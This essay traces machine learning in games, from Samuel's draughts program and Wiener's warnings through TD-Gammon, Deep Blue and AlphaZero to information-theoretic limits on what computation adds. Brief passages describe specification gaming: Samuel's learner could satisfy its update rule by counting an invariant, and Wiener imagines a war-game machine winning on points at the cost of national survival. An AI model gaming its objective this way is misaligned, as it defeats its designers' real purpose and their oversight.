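Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, thought in 1950 that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". He added, in an article excerpted in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily change the program to make it play worse. He thought the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. It would evaluate positions using its designer's rules, so it could beat the designer only by the sheer analysis that Ashby set aside.

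### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent much of his spare time in the 1950s on a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). He chose the game because its rules are simpler than those of chess, and he described the results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Exploring every possible line of play would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of move, which Samuel calculated would take $10^{21}$ centuries even at three billion choices a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, or further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards by minimax to choose a move.

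The score was a sum, which Samuel called a polynomial:

$$S = P + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_{16}x_{16}$$

Here $P$ is the advantage in pieces, with two kings worth three ordinary men. Each $x$ compares the two sides on another feature, such as how many central squares they occupy or how many squares they can move to. Its weight $c$ determines how much that feature counts, and a negative weight makes it a drawback. Samuel fixed $P$ himself and left the program to find the weights.

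After each turn, the program compared its score for the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the new one. The later score is a better guide because more of the consequences have already happened on the board. If the first score was 4 and the second was 10, the first was probably too low, so the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections, and set the weights from that record.

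Samuel noticed that a program using this method could make its earlier and later scores agree perfectly by counting something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, without learning anything about draughts. He prevented this by including the piece advantage in every score.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play.

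In the first test series, Alpha started with equal weights and played extremely badly. After about 20 games, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the 28 games people described it as better than average, though it still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program.

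Beating Samuel was a modest achievement. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, says in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that Samuel admitted he was no expert, and that after some instruction and practice he could beat the program again. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reports instead that the program "now consistently beats him". Wiener and Burck may be describing different versions. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay the masters.

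### What Samuel supplied

Samuel gave the program the rules, the look-ahead procedure, the value of the pieces and the method for adjusting the weights. He also gave it a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time. When a feature repeatedly proved the least useful of the 16, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and tried the next one. Samuel refused to add standard openings or any other human advice.

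The list contained much human knowledge, including the value of guarding the back row, and a critic can fairly say that the program never formed a concept of its own. But Samuel did not know how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt. During the first test series, two features reached the top of the list, dropped away, and later returned with their signs reversed. He had found some of the features more or less by accident. He had also tried and failed to define some concepts that experts seemed to use, which is the kind of difficulty von Neumann expected. He wanted the program to invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

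The result is mixed by Ashby's test. The program found weights that its designer did not know, but he had chosen what it weighed. It could also examine far more positions than he could, so its wins over him do not by themselves show that its judgment was better.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was draughts programs, which he said showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He used them to refute the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People dismissed the dangers of machines because they inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its makers' control.

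Wiener worried that people would understand such machines too late, though he did not claim that the machines were beyond human understanding. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

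Samuel answered in the same journal that September. He wrote, in extracts given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

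Samuel's own program had outplayed him when he said this, but he was mostly talking about purpose, and his program shows how purpose can be separate from skill. In 1959 he had pointed out that reversing the sign of the piece advantage would make the program play "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. With practice, it would get better at losing them. The learning method would be the same, and the program could become more skilful than Samuel at either game, but he would have chosen which game it played.

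So Samuel could say without contradiction that the program played better than he did and that its goal came from him. His claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in is harder to defend. Like Lovelace's remark, it is true if it means only that the program follows its instructions, but Samuel's experiment refutes it if it means that the programmer already had the winning strategy.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later made a similar distinction. He accepted that the designer had, in one sense, built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have beaten it easily. This does not quite follow, since someone can predict every move of the noughts and crosses program and still never beat it. But the argument is reasonable for Samuel's program, which had weaknesses that a player who foresaw its moves could have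 exploited.

Samuel also told Burck that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He added that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine is to simulate. This is the causal adequacy principle applied to understanding. Samuel did understand how to make a machine learn draughts, which his program did not, but he could understand that well while knowing only a little about draughts itself.

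Samuel's remark about the human will raises the question of whether the same reasoning applies to people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of artificial intelligence, said it does. Burck reports their view that genes program a person at birth and experience completes the programming, so people are no less determinate than computers. This view extends Turing's point about teachers and mathematicians to everything a person does. Samuel would have rejected the comparison, but he would have needed an account of the will to explain why.

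Samuel and Wiener disagreed most about control. Samuel expected people's control over machines to grow with their understanding of them. Wiener thought that a fast machine could do damage before anyone understood what it was doing. The bottle factory shows that a machine can do this without a will of its own, so Samuel's denial that machines have wills does not answer Wiener. But Samuel could stop his draughts program whenever he liked, so its unforeseen tactics are not evidence that people were losing control of machines.

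Samuel and Wiener had once held closer views. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener and quotes him as saying that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought Wiener had been too sceptical then about what computers could do, and had later become almost paranoid about automation. He still considered those later fears largely unjustified.

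### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used self-play to teach a neural network backgammon in the early 1990s. Backgammon players roll dice to race their pieces round a board in opposite directions, and landing on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that two dice have 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. That makes several hundred possibilities per turn, too many for a computer to look far ahead, so a strong program must evaluate positions well.

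Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned by imitation from games that he played against himself. His new one, TD-Gammon, learned from the difference between successive predictions. After each move, it changed its network's weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

$Y_t$ is the network's estimate of the outcome at step $t$, such as White's chance of winning. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ describes how a small change in each weight would alter the estimate made at step $k$. The number $\alpha$ keeps the weight changes small, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a surprise affects earlier estimates.

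Suppose White's estimated chance rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in one step. This suggests that 0.60 was too low, so the rule changes the weights in the direction that raises it. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the gradient for the estimate one step earlier counts 0.7 times as much, and the one before that counts 0.49 times as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Samuel had compared successive scores in much the same way, but he had to fix the value of the pieces to keep the scores tied to the game, whereas TD-Gammon's estimates are tied to who won.

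The network began with random weights, so at first it moved at random for both sides. Games between people usually last 50 or 60 moves, but these early games often lasted hundreds or even thousands. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit blots and to avoid leaving its own exposed. At this stage its knowledge amounted to a simple weighted sum, rather like Samuel's polynomial. Later it learned that the value of holding a point on the board depends on where the other pieces are.

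In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the networks only the positions of the pieces, with no advice about good play, and they learned only from their own games. After 200,000 games, the best one played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from Tesauro's games. The new network had also developed patterns of weights resembling useful features that a human expert might have designed. Samuel had not managed to get a program to develop such features itself.

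Tesauro then added the hand-made features from Neurogammon, which made the program much stronger. In late 1991, it lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games. In 1992, an improved version lost by 7 points over 38 games against other top players. A later version played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who trailed until the last game and won by a single point. These are small samples in a game with a lot of luck, but they show that the program was close to the best players. It was almost certainly well ahead of Tesauro, since the program that had imitated his play was far weaker.

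The evidence about TD-Gammon's judgment is better, because experts changed how they played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a piece forward alone to an important point and risking a hit. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured "splitting" the two rearmost pieces instead. After Robertie published this analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting, and some did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting with these rolls had almost disappeared from tournament play.

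The analysis came from "rollouts", in which the program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. TD-Gammon chose the moves for both sides, so a critic could question whether the test was independent, but the dice and the rules decided who won each game. The success of players who adopted the new move is further evidence in its favour.

TD-Gammon passes Ashby's test much more clearly than Samuel's program does. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, told Tesauro that the program judged positions far better than Woolsey himself did, though he could still beat it on some technical points. The dice served as Ashby's random source, and Tesauro thought they helped by leading the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a self-taught program may keep repeating a narrow range of play that never exposes how bad its strategy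 is.

### Deep Blue and Ashby's test

Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips let it examine around 200 million positions a second. Its engineers designed the thousands of features it used to judge those positions, with advice from grandmasters, and set most of the weights by hand.

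Even at that speed, Deep Blue could search only a tiny part of the game. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, gives an average of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, which makes more than $10^{130}$ possible sequences of moves.

A faster program can look further ahead, so it finds more of the consequences of a bad exchange before it has to rely on its scoring formula. This can make up for many flaws in the formula, but it does not correct them. Samuel's program used the results of its search to correct its own scoring. Deep Blue did not do this during its games, so Shannon's complaint that a chess machine would not learn from its mistakes still largely applied to it.

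Deep Blue therefore mostly fails Ashby's test, even though it beat a much stronger opponent than Samuel's program did. It is still a decisive counterexample to the claim about skill. It could beat its engineers, and it beat the world champion, so nobody who contributed to it was as good at chess. A defender of the principle can say that people supplied its judgment and a machine supplied its speed, but must then accept that this combination can outplay all of those people.

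Ensmenger argues that fast searching won chess tournaments but distracted researchers from more fruitful ideas, and that the field produced little theory. TD-Gammon's method was one alternative, but Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for it than backgammon. The value of a chess piece depends heavily on where the other pieces are, so the simple weighted sum that gave TD-Gammon a good start might help little in chess. Chess also has no dice, so a programmer would have to add randomness. Another 20 years passed before AlphaZero learned to play chess at the highest level from its own games alone.

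## Go and chess learned without human games, 2016 to 2026

AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, learned Go partly by imitating people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level.

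AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to DeepMind, the network trained on human games estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search found that the move led to positions it scored highly. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives move 37 as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

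AlphaGo first learned from human games, so a defender of the causal adequacy principle could count thousands of skilled players as part of its total cause. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without those games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge is sometimes too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, and that researchers had long wanted algorithms that could do without it.

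### The training cycle

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which starts with random weights. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in October 2017, describe a cycle that improves it:

1. The network takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, which proposes moves. The other is a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win.
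2. A search looks ahead from the position, using the network to decide which moves to follow and to judge the positions it reaches. It produces a better list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
3. The program chooses a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to what the search found, and its values come closer to who actually won.
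5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

The search usually improves on the network's first proposal because a move is easier to judge after some of its consequences have been worked out. Samuel's draughts program relied on the same fact. The network is then trained to propose immediately the moves that previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better proposals.

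The method of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move in training. In each simulation it follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. At every step along the way it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

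Here $s$ is the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried move $a$ there. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave to the move. The sum under the square root counts the simulations for all the moves $b$ available in the position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ determines how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, and the second favours moves that the network rated as probable or that the search has rarely tried.

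### One position, once round the cycle

Suppose Black has only three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gives the position a value of 0.2, slightly in Black's favour. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 11 times and B five times. The latest simulation found a strong reply to A, which pulled A's average down to 0.1. B's average is 0, and so is C's, because an untried move starts at 0. If $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, the three moves score

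$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{12} = 0.3\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{6} = 0.2\\
\text{C:}\quad & 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{4}{1} = 0.4
\end{aligned}$$

The seventeenth simulation therefore tries C, the move the network rated lowest. Suppose C leads to good positions for Black. Its average rises, the search keeps returning to it, and after 1,600 simulations the counts are 160 for A, 40 for B and 1,400 for C. Dividing by 1,600 gives $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ = (0.1, 0.025, 0.875). The program plays C, and Black eventually wins.

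Training now changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The result $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term is large when the network's prediction of the result was far from $z$. The second is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for the move times the logarithm of the network's probability. It is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that had a high probability in the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in recent games.

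In the example, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$ and the second is about 2.10. If the network had given a value of 0.4 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the terms would have been 0.36 and 0.53. A single training step changes the weights only a little to reduce these terms, and it averages over 2,048 positions from different games. Black might have won this game despite a bad move, but averaging over many games mostly cancels out such luck.

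AlphaGo Zero also has both parts of Ashby's 1952 recipe, a random source and selection. During training, the program mixes noise into the network's proposals at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A newly trained network then plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 per cent.

### Results against AlphaGo and Stockfish

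AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three hours, according to Silver and colleagues, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as the match in Seoul. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48 chips across many machines. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

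AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It allows for draws and generates games with the latest network without testing it first. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, according to DeepMind's first report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Critics objected to the conditions, which included a fixed minute per move and little memory for Stockfish.

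*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) gave a fuller report and answered most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in the computer chess championship it had won. Of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

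| Program | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, a champion shogi program | Won 91.2% of games |

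The training times understate how much work the learning took. During the nine hours of chess training, 5,000 chips played games at once, which is about five years of work for one chip. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play 44 million games. Ashby's argument depended on this kind of speed.

Others have since reproduced the method. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source Go program, modelled on AlphaZero, that won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

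### Judgment or calculation?

Deep Blue had mostly failed Ashby's test of judgment. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, but won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This is good evidence that AlphaZero judged positions better, but not that it computed less, because its large neural network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's scoring formula.

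In a more direct test, Silver and colleagues had the larger AlphaGo Zero network play whichever move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. The network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. An early AlphaGo, which did look ahead, rated 3,144. That program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, who co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, in 2015. So even without search, the network was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional player who worked on AlphaGo Zero. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185.

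The same team also trained an identical network to predict human moves. It chose the professional's move in 54 per cent of test positions, compared with 49 per cent for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program became the stronger player within the first day of training.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in a corner, and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It mastered "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a simple repeated pattern of capture that can run across the whole board.

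In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the network for concepts that human players use, such as whether a player is in check or could capture the opponent's queen. They tried to predict each concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The predictions were poor for an untrained network, but for many concepts accuracy rose quickly after about 32,000 training steps, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Later in training, predictions of the chess engine Stockfish's scores for threats and material became less accurate, which suggests that AlphaZero had moved away from the usual human formulas. The method can show that the network contains this information, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

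### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

To test whether AlphaZero's advantage was more than speed, Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that human players lacked and teach them to four of the world's best players. If its advantage were only speed, people could not learn much from it, because seeing its moves would not help them calculate faster.

They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that whatever separated the versions was something the program had learned near the end of training. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. If $z_t^+$ stands for those numbers at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ for the numbers at the same step of a rejected line, they required

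$$v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

and chose the $v$ with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero. (When the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Each such direction was a candidate concept.

Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To select for novelty, they then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

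The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
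| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square in a single move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but the grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had not seen that it would make this sacrifice possible.

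Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and call it a proof of concept. They divided the puzzles at random between the two rounds, but with so few puzzles one round could still have been easier. No comparison group tried both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though grandmasters already do this in their work and so had less to gain from such a hint. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note that in the last round the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then played another.

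The experiment is still fairly good evidence that AlphaZero had learned ideas that even the best players mostly lacked but could use. Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already changed how backgammon experts opened their games, but those experts learned from its evaluations of particular moves, whereas the grandmasters had to apply what they learned to positions they had not seen.

### Strong play and perfect play

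Go programs that learned by self-play and became far stronger than any person have still lost to opponents who used unusual tactics that would not have fooled a good human player.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) measured how far self-play falls short of perfect play in two games for which a computer can work out the best moves exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses. In both games, the program gets no reward until the end.

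Kong and colleagues trained programs by AlphaZero's method and had each one play itself. In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 79 per cent of the time but made at least one mistake in each of 60 games, usually within the first two moves. In Chomp, the program chose a best move 61 per cent of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47 per cent on a 10 × 11 board, again with no perfect game in 60. But in sample games on square boards, it played a winning move whenever it had one.

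Square boards may be easier because they have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies every move the opponent makes. Nobody knows a comparable rule for rectangles in general.

The training cycle helps explain the failures. If a network misjudges positions, the search that relies on it produces bad training targets, and the next network learns the same mistake. A program can also keep beating earlier versions of itself without ever finding the best move. When the researchers added a training signal from the exact solver, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 × 11 board. In Connect Four the signal helped, but the program still played no perfect games. A much longer run without the solver might also have done better.

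These results show a limit to what self-play guarantees, and that limit doesn't depend on how well the designers play. The exact solver did better because these games are small enough for it to work out the best moves, which nobody can do for chess or Go.

### What the designers supplied

DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, which the search used to generate legal moves and score finished games. They gave the network the board as a grid, along with information about special rules such as castling. They used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random noise, and counted very long chess and shogi games as draws. They also chose the network's architecture, the search method, the loss function and the training settings, and supplied the chips. They had also given AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program, the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations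 and reflections.

The designers did not supply any human games, opening moves or piece values. Samuel had given his program piece values and a list of features, whereas AlphaZero had to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn. In Go, all earlier programs had a rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid this beginner's mistake.

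A critic can rightly reply that the choice of method contained a great deal of human knowledge. Researchers had spent decades finding out which kinds of search and network work well in games, and the AlphaGo team had already built a champion. But this was knowledge of how to make a program learn, and very little of it was about chess. AlphaZero began with random moves and the rules of chess, which a person can learn in an afternoon. It used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, so the differences between its strategies for the three games had to come from their rules and from what happened when it played them.

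## Whether computation can add information, 1948 to 2026

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess and a way to learn, and got back a network of tens of millions of numbers that plays far better than they do. By the two standard measures of information, the finished network contains almost nothing more than they put in, though it seems to contain much more. The theorems behind this result are the closest mathematics comes to the causal adequacy principle.

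### Two theorems about processing data

One theorem belongs to the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, which measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one *bit*. Let $W$ be something we want to know about, $X$ some data about it, and $Y$ anything that we compute from $X$. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $W$. The *data processing inequality* is

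$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W).$$

Suppose a friend tosses a coin and reports the result over a bad phone line, so that the listener hears the right answer nine times in ten. The report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If the listener passes it on over an equally bad line, the next person hears the right answer 82 per cent of the time and gets only 0.32 bits. No analysis of the first report can extract more than 0.53 bits about the toss without another source of information about it.

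The other theorem uses a measure named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If $f$ is a procedure that turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x)) \leq K(x) + K(f) + c.$$

The proof combines the shortest program for $x$ with the shortest program for $f$, adding an instruction to run the second on the output of the first. The result is a program for $f(x)$, so the shortest such program cannot be longer. The constant $c$ covers the added instruction and depends on the programming language but not on $x$.

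In the noughts and crosses example, $x$ is the rules, $f$ is the minimax method, and $f(x)$ could be a list of all 255,168 games with the value of every position. The moves alone would take about 2.1 million digits to write out. But a page of code, perhaps 2,000 characters, generates the whole list, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 16,000 bits. By this measure, the list contains no more information than the code.

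By contrast, fewer than one in $10^{30}$ lists of a million coin tosses has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than lists. A list of tosses, though useless, therefore contains far more information than a complete guide to noughts and crosses.

These theorems measure cause and effect separately and rule out some effects, neither of which Descartes could do. For example, a page of code cannot print a typical list of a million coin tosses without a source of randomness. The theorems also compare the effect with the total cause, because the bound includes the procedure as well as its input.

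### Why the theorems do not limit skill

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in AlphaZero's network came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is a fairly short program. Suppose we allow 100,000 bytes for everything, including the random seed. If the run can be repeated exactly, the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished network is at most about 100,000 bytes, even though its 20 million numbers take up 80 million bytes when stored in the usual way. Finzi and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

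Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. By this measure, publishing the product of two 300-digit primes reveals almost as much as publishing the primes themselves, since a short program could recover them by trying every possible divisor. That program would not finish within the lifetime of the sun. Perfect chess also has a short description, because minimax would find it given enough time, but the search would take too long for anyone to use it to choose a move.

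Mathematics is similar. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, the blogger kothasuhas considers all the theorems that a computer can check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A short program can generate them by trying every string of symbols and keeping those that pass the check. The whole collection therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but knowing this would not help a mathematician prove anything.

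So the bound on complexity is true, but it does not limit skill at chess, because even perfect play has a complexity below the bound. More complexity also does not mean more skill. Filling AlphaZero's network with 80 million bytes of genuine coin tosses would make its Kolmogorov complexity much higher, but it would then play nonsensical moves.

Kolmogorov complexity makes precise the weaker reading of "contain", on which a cause contains whatever it can produce. The rules and the training program contain AlphaZero's skill in that sense, but not in the sense of being able to play.

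The data processing inequality limits what a program can learn about the outside world. A program that has only the rules of chess cannot work out which opening its next opponent likes, however long it runs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept both theorems as upper limits. They argue that with limited resources, different procedures can still make very different parts of the same information usable.

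### A measure for observers with limited time

Finzi and colleagues proposed *epiplexity* in January 2026 to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It builds on an older idea, the two-part code, which describes data with a program that captures its patterns, followed by the details the program doesn't determine. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more bits than it adds to the first.

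Suppose a file of English text takes up a million bits, and three programs are available:

| What the program knows | Length of program | Bits still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| How common each letter is | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 |
| Grammar and common phrases | 150,000 | 400,000 | 550,000 |

The program that models grammar gives the shortest total. Its length, 150,000 bits, is the file's epiplexity. The remaining 400,000 bits are the file's *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. If that program is too slow for some observer, the best choice is the one that models letter frequencies, and the file's epiplexity for that observer is only 5,000 bits.

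In the formal definition, $X$ is the data, treated as a random draw from some source, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can assign a probability to any possible data, and generate samples, within $T$ steps. The best program is

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

$|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible data. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual data. If the program gives the data a probability of 1/8, that takes three bits. The epiplexity is $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, and the time-bounded entropy is $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$.

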